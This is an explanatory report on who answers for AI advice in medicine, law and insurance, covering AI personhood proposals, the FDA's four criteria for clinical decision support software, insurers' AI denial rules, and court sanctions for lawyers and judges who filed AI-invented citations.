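Arguably, nobody needs to punish the software, because firms already answer for their employees and products. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal called this a "remarkable" submission and rejected it, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recounts.

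This reply works when a firm has taken on the relevant duty. A registered adviser that uses AI, for example, still owes its clients loyalty. But a person who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a pension may have no adviser. Sebastian Benthall of New York University, whom IBTimes UK also quotes, considers it unresolved whether people can rely on a product for such advice if no company with a fiduciary duty backs it.

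Lo's argument also partly applies to firms that do accept the duty. Shareholders may bear the fine, while the manager who bought an error-prone system keeps a bonus or has already left. Regulators could restore some personal deterrence by penalising the managers who approve such systems. How much a firm must pay an injured client depends on liability rules, which vary by field and country.

### Proposals to make AI a legal person

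No AI system is a legal person today, but a legislature could give one that status, which companies already have. The system could then own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but the EU has since abandoned the idea, as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes.

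Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, argues that most legal systems could grant AI legal personhood, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. He mainly worries that companies would use it to shield themselves from liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the victim, even if the car owned nothing. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes the same danger and favours tracing culpability to the humans involved.

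A legislature could address the objection that an AI person would have no money to pay damages by requiring each one to hold a compensation fund. But it could equally require the manufacturer to hold the fund or buy insurance, without making the software a person. Chesterman prefers such measures, along with traceable code and strict duties of oversight. His options for more advanced systems include a limited "agency status" for uses such as automated trading. The system could act on a person's behalf but never in its own name, and a human or company would still be liable.

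Legal personhood would be more useful for an AI system that has no identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and so runs indefinitely. The paper compares such systems to ships, which can cause great harm while their owners are far away and hard to reach. Maritime law allows claims against the ship itself, and similar claims against an AI system could give victims access to its assets. This is a good argument about compensation, but it matters little in medicine, law or investment as long as a licensed person or registered firm must take responsibility for the work.

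*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that as AI systems act more independently, courts that keep classing them as objects may produce convoluted and conflicting rulings. That could become a real problem, although the Air Canada tribunal reached its decision without a new legal category.

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve US states since 2022 that would deny AI legal personhood, declare it non-conscious or do something related. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed such laws. One aim of supporters is to keep humans accountable for harm. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) calls the laws premature and objects that they close the question permanently.

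The bills' provisions differ considerably in practical value. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from personhood, but a declaration about sentience does not help a patient injured by an AI error. A Kentucky proposal, which James (2026) describes in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, addresses the liability shield more directly because it would also stop people from using AI to escape criminal liability. If a law only denied AI personhood, the injured patient would still have to establish which person or company was responsible.

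## Where does medicine draw the line between support and decision?

US law broadly treats software as support for a medical decision if a health professional can check the grounds for its advice, and otherwise as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does not review support software, so patients depend on the professional to catch its mistakes. Companies often need the FDA's clearance or approval before they can sell software that counts as a device.

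Congress drew this line in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excludes some clinical decision support from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January 2026, explains how the agency reads the law. It binds nobody, but it tells companies which products the agency intends to pursue. A software function escapes device regulation only if it meets all four criteria:

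1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support a health professional, or give the professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
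4. Its purpose is also to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, and so not rely mainly on them.

The FDA applies the test to each function separately, so one product can be partly a device.

### Images, signals and text

The first two criteria sort software by the data it uses. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information. Software that analyses a pattern is a device, and a pattern can be a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor or even five consecutive intervals between heartbeats.

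The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings and recommends a specific diagnosis. If the program analyses the scan itself to produce the findings, it is a device that the FDA will oversee. Both programs could give a physician the same conclusion, but in the first case a radiologist has already interpreted the image.

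These data criteria are fairly easy to apply, but they are a poor measure of influence. Congress wrote them in 2016, and language models can now diagnose difficult cases from text alone. The data criteria therefore miss some of the most capable software, which makes the other two criteria more important.

### Recommending without directing

The FDA interprets the third criterion as covering software that informs or influences a professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. Drug interaction warnings, summaries of patient data and lists of treatment options can meet the criterion, even if the options are ranked by priority, such as treatments for a patient's glaucoma. Retrieving, summarising and ranking can therefore all count as support, but giving a specific diagnosis or treatment directive does not.

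The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, applied this strictly. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote its statement that software offering a single, specific solution instead of a list was a device. The guidance also classed software that gives a risk score for a specific disease as a device. The FDA dropped both statements in January 2026. Software that gives one specific answer still fails the third criterion, so it is still legally a device. But the FDA now intends to use "enforcement discretion", which means not enforcing the device rules, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the agency can withdraw this discretion later.

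The guidance pairs examples that qualify for this leniency with similar ones that do not. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explain why in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, their slides for a public briefing in March.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA will oversee it as a device | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours | Too little time for review |
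| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Analyses a signal |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself | Analyses a medical image |
| Chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Chooses a pathway for acute back pain after an injury | Too little time for review |
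| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care | Too little time for review |

Some of the FDA's examples stretch the idea that only one option is appropriate. The back pain software chooses between conservative treatment and referral to a surgical specialist, either of which a doctor might reasonably consider. Deciding that only one suits the patient is a judgement, and the software makes it before the doctor sees anything. Another example allows software to present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but the FDA gives no figure for how improbable they must be.

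The FDA expects the professional to review, revise and finalise the software's output. That is a safeguard if the professional thinks about the alternatives. Unlike a single recommendation, a ranked list reminds a hurried doctor that alternatives exist. But the 2022 rule was clumsy, because it could force a developer to pad a list with drugs no sensible doctor would choose. The 2026 policy fixes that problem by leaving more of the decision to the software.

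### Why urgent uses still fail

The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a doctor who must act within minutes is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of a recommendation. Such software includes sepsis alarms and programs that advise whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. Enforcement discretion does not apply to it, because that covers only software that meets every criterion except the third.

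The agency also argues that automation bias increases under time pressure, citing a single conference paper from 2004. That is weak evidence for a broad rule, but the rule does not really depend on it, because a doctor with two minutes cannot read a clinical study, however sceptical they are.

It is harder to say which uses are urgent. Gonzalez and Newberger complain that the FDA rejects a 24-hour cardiovascular prediction without saying what period would be acceptable. In the transcript of the FDA's March briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Deoras replied that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could still pass. Use in intensive care does not settle whether software is urgent either. Urgency depends on how long the professional has to consider the advice. This is a better test than how far ahead the software predicts, but it is harder for a developer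 to apply.

The FDA uses the software's intended use to judge whether a professional has time to check its advice, and the FDA's examples of software that passes assume a professional with enough time and training. Software that gives advice about a non-urgent condition would still pass even in a clinic too busy for its doctors to check that advice, because the clinic's schedule is not part of the software's design.

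When software for urgent decisions fails the test, the FDA can still authorise it as a device. The agency has authorised some devices that make a diagnosis without a doctor's interpretation.

### Software that advises patients

The exclusion covers only software for health professionals. A program that gives patients recommendations about diagnosing or treating a disease is a device, even if a doctor could use identical code without FDA review. One of the FDA's examples is a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from food, blood glucose and planned exercise. It does not qualify for the exclusion because its user is not a professional and because the patient needs the answer quickly.

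This follows from the purpose of the exclusion, since few patients have the training to check the grounds for a dose. But the FDA's definition of "health care professional" includes nurses, pharmacists, social workers and technologists. Many of them could not lawfully make the decision the software recommends, so the user may not be the person accountable for it.

Many consumer health products remain outside FDA review because they avoid diagnosis and treatment. MedTech Dive cites Dexcom, which added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024. The feature offers personalised wellness recommendations, and Dexcom said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA before release.

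### Can a clinician review the basis of a model's answer?

The fourth criterion comes closer than anything else in US device law to requiring independent review. The FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and the patients it suits, identify the information it uses, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the output flag any of the patient's data that is missing or corrupted.

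Two examples in the guidance illustrate this. Both are programs that search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and lists the warnings on each drug's label, so it is not a device. The depression program identifies the patient data it used but provides neither the full reports nor the best-matching studies, so it is a device. Both programs may rank treatments equally well, but only the cancer program gives the doctor enough information to check the ranking.

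A third program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but it still fails the criterion, which concerns what the doctor can check, not how much data the developer used. The doctor cannot see which parts of the record the program used or which variables most influenced its advice, and does not know enough about the training and test data to judge whether its results apply to other patients.

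The 2026 version puts more emphasis on usability and advises developers to avoid information overload by presenting the most decision-relevant information first. This is sensible, since few doctors will read a long technical description between appointments. But the developer then chooses which reasons the doctor sees first, and a summary of reasons, like a summary of a patient's record, can omit something important.

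Large language models make the criterion harder to apply because "basis" can mean either the process that produced the answer or the facts and sources that would justify it. A doctor cannot review the process, and FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) acknowledges that even developers typically cannot know everything in the training data. But if a model recommends stopping a painkiller, quotes the patient's latest kidney test and links to the relevant guideline, the doctor can, without understanding the neural network, check both and decide whether the advice follows.

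The FDA seems to accept something like the second meaning. At the March briefing, Deoras said that a language model may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. This is reasonable, because a doctor who consults a colleague also checks the colleague's reasons without being able to observe the thinking that produced them.

A doctor can confirm that a guideline supports the recommended drug and still not notice that the model left out a better one. A diagnosis that rests on many weak clues is also harder to check than a dose that follows from one rule. The FDA wants professionals to know how the developer tested the software and on whom, but Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that companies building on another firm's model may lack information about its training,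 evaluation and updates. A narrow tool that retrieves passages from named guidelines could plausibly meet the fourth criterion, but a model that answers from its training without giving sources probably could not.

Nobody has to prove that doctors review the basis for an AI's recommendations. The FDA says developers may need to test usability in some cases, but Deoras had no specific recommendations on what evidence would be enough. Trials of doctors using AI are a better guide to whether doctors catch its errors.

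### Asking a general chatbot for a diagnosis

Suppose a physician types a patient's symptoms, vital signs and blood results into a general-purpose chatbot and asks what is wrong. Typed text does not break the rule on images and signals, though an uploaded X-ray would. A list of possible diagnoses would be acceptable as support, and a single diagnosis might qualify for enforcement discretion. But the chatbot would not qualify for the exclusion, because its maker offers it to everyone, not specifically to health professionals, and it probably fails the fourth criterion as well.

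A general chatbot needs the exclusion only if it would otherwise meet the definition of a device, which depends on whether its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. According to the FDA's 2024 paper, companies do not generally intend foundation models, the general-purpose models on which chatbots run, for use as devices. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the agency's authority. The best classification today is therefore that the general chatbot is not a device, even when the physician asks it this question.

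If a company adapted the same model for diagnosis, tested it on clinical cases and sold it to hospitals, it would have to meet the four criteria or follow device rules. A company that made no medical claims would face neither requirement, although a doctor might rely on its chatbot just as heavily. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

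A disclaimer does not always protect the maker, because a product's intended use depends on objective evidence of the maker's intention. Under the FDA regulation, which FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* reproduces, that evidence can include advertising, the product's design, the circumstances of its distribution, and the maker's knowledge that people use it for a purpose it is neither labelled nor advertised for. But if the FDA has already authorised a device or exempted it from premarket notification, the maker's knowledge that health professionals use it for something else is not enough on its own to prove a new intended use.

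A general chatbot has no such authorisation or exemption, so the limit does not clearly protect its developer. If a developer knew that thousands of doctors used its chatbot for diagnosis and advertised the chatbot's scores on tests of diagnostic skill to attract more, the FDA could argue that the developer intended that use. But doctors' use matters here only as evidence of the developer's intent. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the CJEU asked how heavily lenders relied on the score, whatever its supplier called it.

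The FDA may revisit parts of its approach. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI and invited comments until 19 October. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the FDA's proposal to assess risk by combining the harm a wrong output could cause with how much the software does. The software's role can range from giving information, to directing an action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to full autonomy. The FDA also raises the possibility of a competency assessment modelled partly on medical training and licensing.

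These ideas would help the FDA judge a device but would not settle which chatbots are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) criticises the FDA's discussion paper for leaving that question open. The FDA stresses that the paper changes no policy. When MedTech Dive reported on the paper, the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI.

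### What the physician still owes

A physician who uses a chatbot that the FDA does not regulate still has a professional duty to the patient. In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors, issued guidance that holds physicians responsible for how they use AI. The Federation expects physicians who follow an AI's recommendation to be able to give a rationale for doing so. Adopting a recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well.

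The FDA asks whether software makes review possible. The Federation goes further and expects the physician to have reasons for a decision. But its guidance is only advisory, and state boards usually learn of a problem through a complaint, long after the decision.

The Federation also expects physicians who use AI but depart from its advice to document why. That makes sense as record-keeping, but it could discourage disagreement. A busy doctor who agrees with the software may write nothing extra, while one who disagrees has to write an explanation that a lawyer may later read. Boards could reduce this imbalance by asking for a short reason in both cases when the decision is serious.

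The UK's General Medical Council, which registers doctors and can bring proceedings to remove them from practice, applies its ordinary professional standards to doctors' use of AI. Doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when they use it, and the Council's prescribing guidance makes them responsible for the prescriptions they sign. This responsibility is the same if software drafted the prescription.

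The American Medical Association, which has no power over medical licences, prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to emphasise that the technology should assist doctors. Its 2024 principles generally call for a qualified person who can override an AI system in medical decisions, and for doctors to apply their judgment earlier in a patient's care as the potential for harm rises. This complements the FDA's rule on urgent software, because a doctor who becomes involved only when the alarm sounds has little chance to question it.

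All three bodies place the decision with the doctor, but they cannot ensure that the doctor has enough time to make it. If a hospital requires doctors to use a system but leaves them too little time to check it, these standards could make the doctor what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. The AMA argues that whoever mandates an AI system should bear the liability if the mandate prevents doctors from reducing the risk. Courts will have to decide how far malpractice law assigns liability this way.

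### Insurers' decisions to refuse treatment

A doctor may prescribe a treatment that the patient's insurer then refuses to cover as not medically necessary. The refusal is not formally a medical decision, but a patient who cannot afford the treatment may go without it. The FDA's four criteria have little bearing on such refusals because they concern advice to clinicians about care, so lawmakers have written separate rules.

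California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers may still use AI, but the tool must not base its output solely on data about a group of patients. This last restriction targets the kind of group-based prediction that SCHUFA made.

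The restriction applies only to refusals, so insurers can still automate approvals. This is sensible because a mistaken denial can leave a patient without treatment, whereas a mistaken approval mainly costs the insurer money. The law does not cover everyone, because states generally cannot apply their insurance laws to employers that fund their own health plans. For Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, federal rules separately require a physician or other suitable professional to review any denial based on medical necessity.

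A clinician's signature may be weak evidence of medical review if the clinician approves denials in bulk. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, with the help of a computer system that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and tests. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of its process.

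Arizona addresses this problem more directly. Under a law in force since July 2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review a denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Regulators could enforce such a rule by asking insurers for records of what each reviewer opened and for how long, since a 1.2-second review would be difficult to defend.

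## What must lawyers and judges decide for themselves?

Lawyers must decide for themselves what to put before a court, after checking the facts and authorities behind it, and judges must decide the case. AI can research and draft for both. No US agency reviews legal software before it goes on sale, as the FDA does for many medical devices, so clients and courts depend on the person who signs the document.

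### What a lawyer's signature certifies

The federal rule on signatures, *Rule 11. Signing Pleadings, Motions, and Other Papers*, requires at least one lawyer to sign every filing in a US federal civil case. People without a lawyer sign for themselves. By signing a filing, or by later relying on it in court, the signer certifies four things to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances":

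- the filing has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay;
- existing law supports its legal arguments, or there is a serious argument for changing the law;
- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation;
- its denials of the other side's claims have a reasonable basis.

A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have looked into its claims, so they can lose an argument or misread a difficult statute without breaking the rule. But honest belief is not enough, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Business Guides* (1991). Business Guides published trade directories and planted false entries in them to catch copiers. It accused a competitor of copying ten of these entries. The judge's law clerk telephoned the businesses listed and found within an hour that nine of the ten entries were accurate, so they were not evidence of copying. The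 company had believed its claim, but the courts penalised it for signing without a similar check.

Rule 11 applies in the same way whoever or whatever wrote the text, so it covers AI without amendment. But Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what the signature means. AI makes this old problem worse, because a lawyer can now sign a brief before anyone has read the cases it cites.

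### The duties in ABA Formal Opinion 512

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body for US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024 to explain how its model ethics rules apply to generative AI. Each state adopts its own version of these rules, so the opinion guides state regulators but does not bind them.

JD Supra's *ABA Issues Formal Guidance for Use of Generative AI* explains that competence requires a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, but not technical expertise. How much lawyers must check depends on the tool and the task. To protect confidentiality, a lawyer must get the client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Candour to the court means checking citations before filing and correcting any false statement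 afterwards. Managers must supervise by setting clear policies on AI and training their staff.

A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes giving an AI tool the facts can charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. Lawyers also generally can't charge for learning to use a tool, unless the client asked for that particular one, according to Ezel's *What do the ethics rules require of a lawyer*. A lawyer who has agreed a fixed fee earns nothing extra for checking a draft, and so has more reason to skip it than one who bills by the hour.

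Opinion 512 also prohibits lawyers from relying on AI alone to advise a client, negotiate a claim or do anything else that needs a lawyer's own judgment. A lawyer may still start from an AI draft of the advice. On the ladder of roles, AI can go as far as recommending one option, but the lawyer must decide whether to adopt it.

### Fabricated citations as evidence about checking

A language model can invent a judgment with a plausible name and reference number, which lawyers call a hallucination. A lawyer who files one has almost certainly not checked it, because anyone who looks up a fictitious case will fail to find it. This makes hallucinated cases unusually good evidence of whether lawyers check their citations.

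The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. One of his lawyers asked ChatGPT for precedents, and a colleague signed the brief without reading the cases, six of which did not exist. When the court demanded copies, the lawyers filed extracts that ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) says appeals courts now quote this line to other lawyers. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty, but added that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for help.

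English judges went further in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a High Court ruling on two cases. In one, a barrister seeking temporary housing for a client cited a nonexistent case, *El Gendi*, using the reference number of a dispute over a charity's business rates. In the other, a solicitor relied on research that his client had done with AI.

The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, even if someone else did the research. It compared this to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. The possible penalties range from a public reprimand to referral to the police, but the court said a reprimand alone would rarely be enough. It also warned managing partners and heads of chambers that future hearings would examine what they had done to prevent misuse.

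These warnings did not stop the problem. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The legal data company Vaquill (2026) analysed the 1,492 US entries on 12 October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, with 361 in 2026 by then.

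The number of cases may now be falling. Robert gives worldwide totals of 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models, which is plausible, but the recent figures are incomplete. The four totals add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, yet Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database at only 712 cases in late December 2025. Charlotin has apparently added more than 200 older cases since then, and will probably add more from recent months too. The database also cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many fictitious cases went unnoticed.

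### What the sanctions punish

Courts punish lawyers for filing work they haven't checked, not for using AI. In December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court referred a lawyer to its disciplinary counsel over two fictitious cases in her brief, although she denied that AI had written that part. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the court did not determine where the cases came from, because lawyers must verify their citations either way. An English judge has even let successful litigants recover the £1,488 cost of an AI research tool from the losing side, according to Rose's *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* (2026).

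Using a specialist legal product does not excuse a lawyer for AI errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools. The tools it tested are now old, and their successors are probably better. But in *United States v. Farris* (2026), where a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal suppliers.

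Lawyers may also misunderstand what their software does. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed her AI platform was connected to Westlaw and checked citations itself. It was not, and nonexistent authorities appeared in eight filings.

Judges do not always penalise lawyers for mistakes. Charlotin records that in *Gharavi v. Google* (2026), a lawyer cited a nonexistent case after relying on Bloomberg Law. The judge found the error inadvertent and refused to impose sanctions, because the lawyer had been neither reckless nor dishonest.

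Courts also punish lawyers for how they respond once someone finds the error. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined one lawyer $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lower if she had been more forthcoming. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and made a similar remark about disclosure. Most penalties are milder than suspension. Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 US lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction, and the median payment, where there was one, was $3,000.

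### Errors that a citation check misses

If models invent fewer cases, the remaining errors will be harder to find. Hicks matches four kinds of error to the checks that catch them.

| Error in the brief | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | Looking up the citation |
| The case is real but does not support the point | Reading the case |
| A court has since overturned the case | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a judgment |
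| The brief gives up a point or drops a strong argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Confirming that cited cases exist takes much less time than reading them. If a brief cites 20 cases, a lawyer can confirm that they all exist in 20 minutes, at a minute each. Reading them at 15 minutes each takes five hours. A court can easily prove that a lawyer didn't check whether the cases exist, but it may never discover that the lawyer didn't read them.

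In *Leiske v. Kidd*, decided by Delaware's Court of Chancery in November 2026, a lawyer cited real cases but included quotations that did not appear in them. When told, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept his inaccurate account of the cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but did not penalise the firm. A policy and a training course can satisfy a manager's formal duties, but someone still has to check the cited cases.

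The last row of the table matters most for deciding what to delegate. Hicks reports that in recent tests even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up. No database can flag such a concession as an error, because it might be sensible tactics in another case. Whether to concede depends on what the client wants and can bear to lose, so the lawyer must make that choice with the client.

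### Should lawyers have to declare that they used AI?

Courts disagree about whether the existing duties need reinforcing. Florida changed its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and that they have cited them accurately. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI and decided against one. In England, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, also rejected a general declaration of AI use in October 2026. It recommended that lawyers who put their names to a document take professional responsibility for it, without having to disclose AI help.

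The Council's approach is better for legal argument. A judge can't learn from a statement that a lawyer used AI whether the lawyer checked the result, and the statement will be even less useful once nearly every lawyer uses AI. Florida's rule avoids this problem because it concerns verification, though it largely repeats what a lawyer's signature should already mean.

Witness evidence is different because its value depends on the words being the witness's own. The Council would require witnesses of fact to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). It would also require expert witnesses to disclose enough about their AI use for the other side to test their evidence.

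In one English case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked it to write the "most tear-jerking" personal statement, to obtain the highest sentence. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal condemned the practice but left the offender's four-year sentence in place. Even a statement with no factual mistakes would have misled the court about how the mother expressed herself.

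### What *Mazur* suggests about delegation

English law reserves the "conduct of litigation", which includes starting and pursuing a court claim, for authorised people such as solicitors. Anyone else who conducts litigation commits a crime. *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* concerned how much of this work a solicitor can delegate.

The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys sued two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, for unpaid fees. It used another firm, where an employee without a practising certificate signed the details of the claim. In September 2025, the High Court held that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor but could not conduct litigation, even under supervision. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* describes the alarm this caused, because many firms routinely delegated such work and might have committed an offence.

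The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in March 2026. It held that unauthorised staff may carry out tasks within the conduct of litigation on behalf of an authorised person, who must retain responsibility and properly direct, supervise and control the work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the solicitor is then the one carrying on the litigation. The test is therefore who is responsible in substance, not who typed or signed the document. Bristol Law Society's *Mazur* warns that inadequate supervision can still lead to criminal liability, and notes that the court left the details to regulators.

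The judgment concerned people, but by analogy a solicitor could let an AI system draft a claim, and perhaps file it, while remaining responsible and in control. *Ayinde* supports the analogy because it treats AI research much like a trainee's. The Solicitors Regulation Authority had already approved an AI-based law firm in 2025, as Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reports. If no lawyer is involved, the question is whether the developer is practising law without a licence, as an insurer alleges according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026).

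Supervising software is least like supervising clerks when a firm handles many claims. A debt recovery firm might issue 10,000 similar claims a year. A solicitor who spent an entire 1,760-hour working year supervising them would have less than 11 minutes for each. When clerks prepare the claims, their salaries limit how many the firm can start, and a good clerk will bring an unusual case to the solicitor. Software removes that limit and may not recognise the unusual case. Regulators could reasonably let a solicitor check only a sample of routine claims, provided that the solicitor personally reviews any that the debtor disputes.

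### What official guidance allows judges to do

Most official guidance lets judges use AI to organise material but forbids or discourages them from delegating the decision. English guidance, first issued in December 2023, accepts AI for summarising long texts and administrative work. It calls AI a poor way to find new legal information that the judge cannot verify independently, and makes judges personally responsible for whatever is issued in their name. The US federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 permits experiments with AI but cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases. It tells judges and staff to verify everything AI produces.

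Some courts are stricter. The High Court of Kerala, in India, told the state's district judges in July 2025 not to use AI to reach any finding, order or judgment under any circumstances, though they may use approved tools for limited purposes. Canada's Federal Court has promised not to use AI in making its judgments without first consulting the public.

The English guidance is arguably too permissive about summaries and too cautious about research. A judge can look up a suspicious case in a minute, but a judge who reads a summary of 400 pages of evidence may never learn that it omits a letter that could reverse the decision, as the missing test result did in the medical example. The judge could reduce this risk by sending the summary to both sides and asking what is missing, since each side has a strong reason to find omissions that hurt its case.

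### The orders that US judges withdrew

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out errors in them. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had refused to dismiss an investor lawsuit. His opinion contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in education. His order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

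Both judges explained themselves in letters that Senator Charles Grassley published in October 2025. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and Wingate that a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool, to help with drafting. Both said the drafts had gone out before their usual review, and both tightened their procedures.

As in the lawyers' cases, someone junior used AI and the person whose name was on the document did not check it. But Rule 11 does not apply to judges, so neither judge faced the fine that a lawyer might have paid. The main safeguard was that lawyers on the losing side read the orders closely, which a person without a lawyer might not have managed.

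Errors can also pass from lawyers to judges, because US trial judges often sign orders that the winning side has drafted. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), Georgia's Court of Appeals threw out a divorce order that relied on two fictitious cases and that the husband's lawyer had apparently drafted. Charlotin lists another Georgia order, which the state's Supreme Court vacated in May 2026, and identifies both the prosecutor and the judge as users of the false material. Charlotin also lists a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled for the same kind of error.

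The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case, unless they qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption. From December 2027, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Tools for purely administrative work, such as removing names from published judgments, are not in this class. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision. Because the classification depends on the use the provider intends, it may not cover a general chatbot that a law clerk uses.

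### Could an AI system judge a case?

The main argument against AI judges is about authority more than accuracy. A losing party has to obey a judgment even if they think it is wrong, but they have some reason to accept it if a judge considered their arguments, gave reasons and must answer for those reasons on appeal. A language model's written reasons may not show how it reached the result. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), add that in a democracy those who judge should be open to judgment themselves, and software, unlike a human judge, could never be a defendant.

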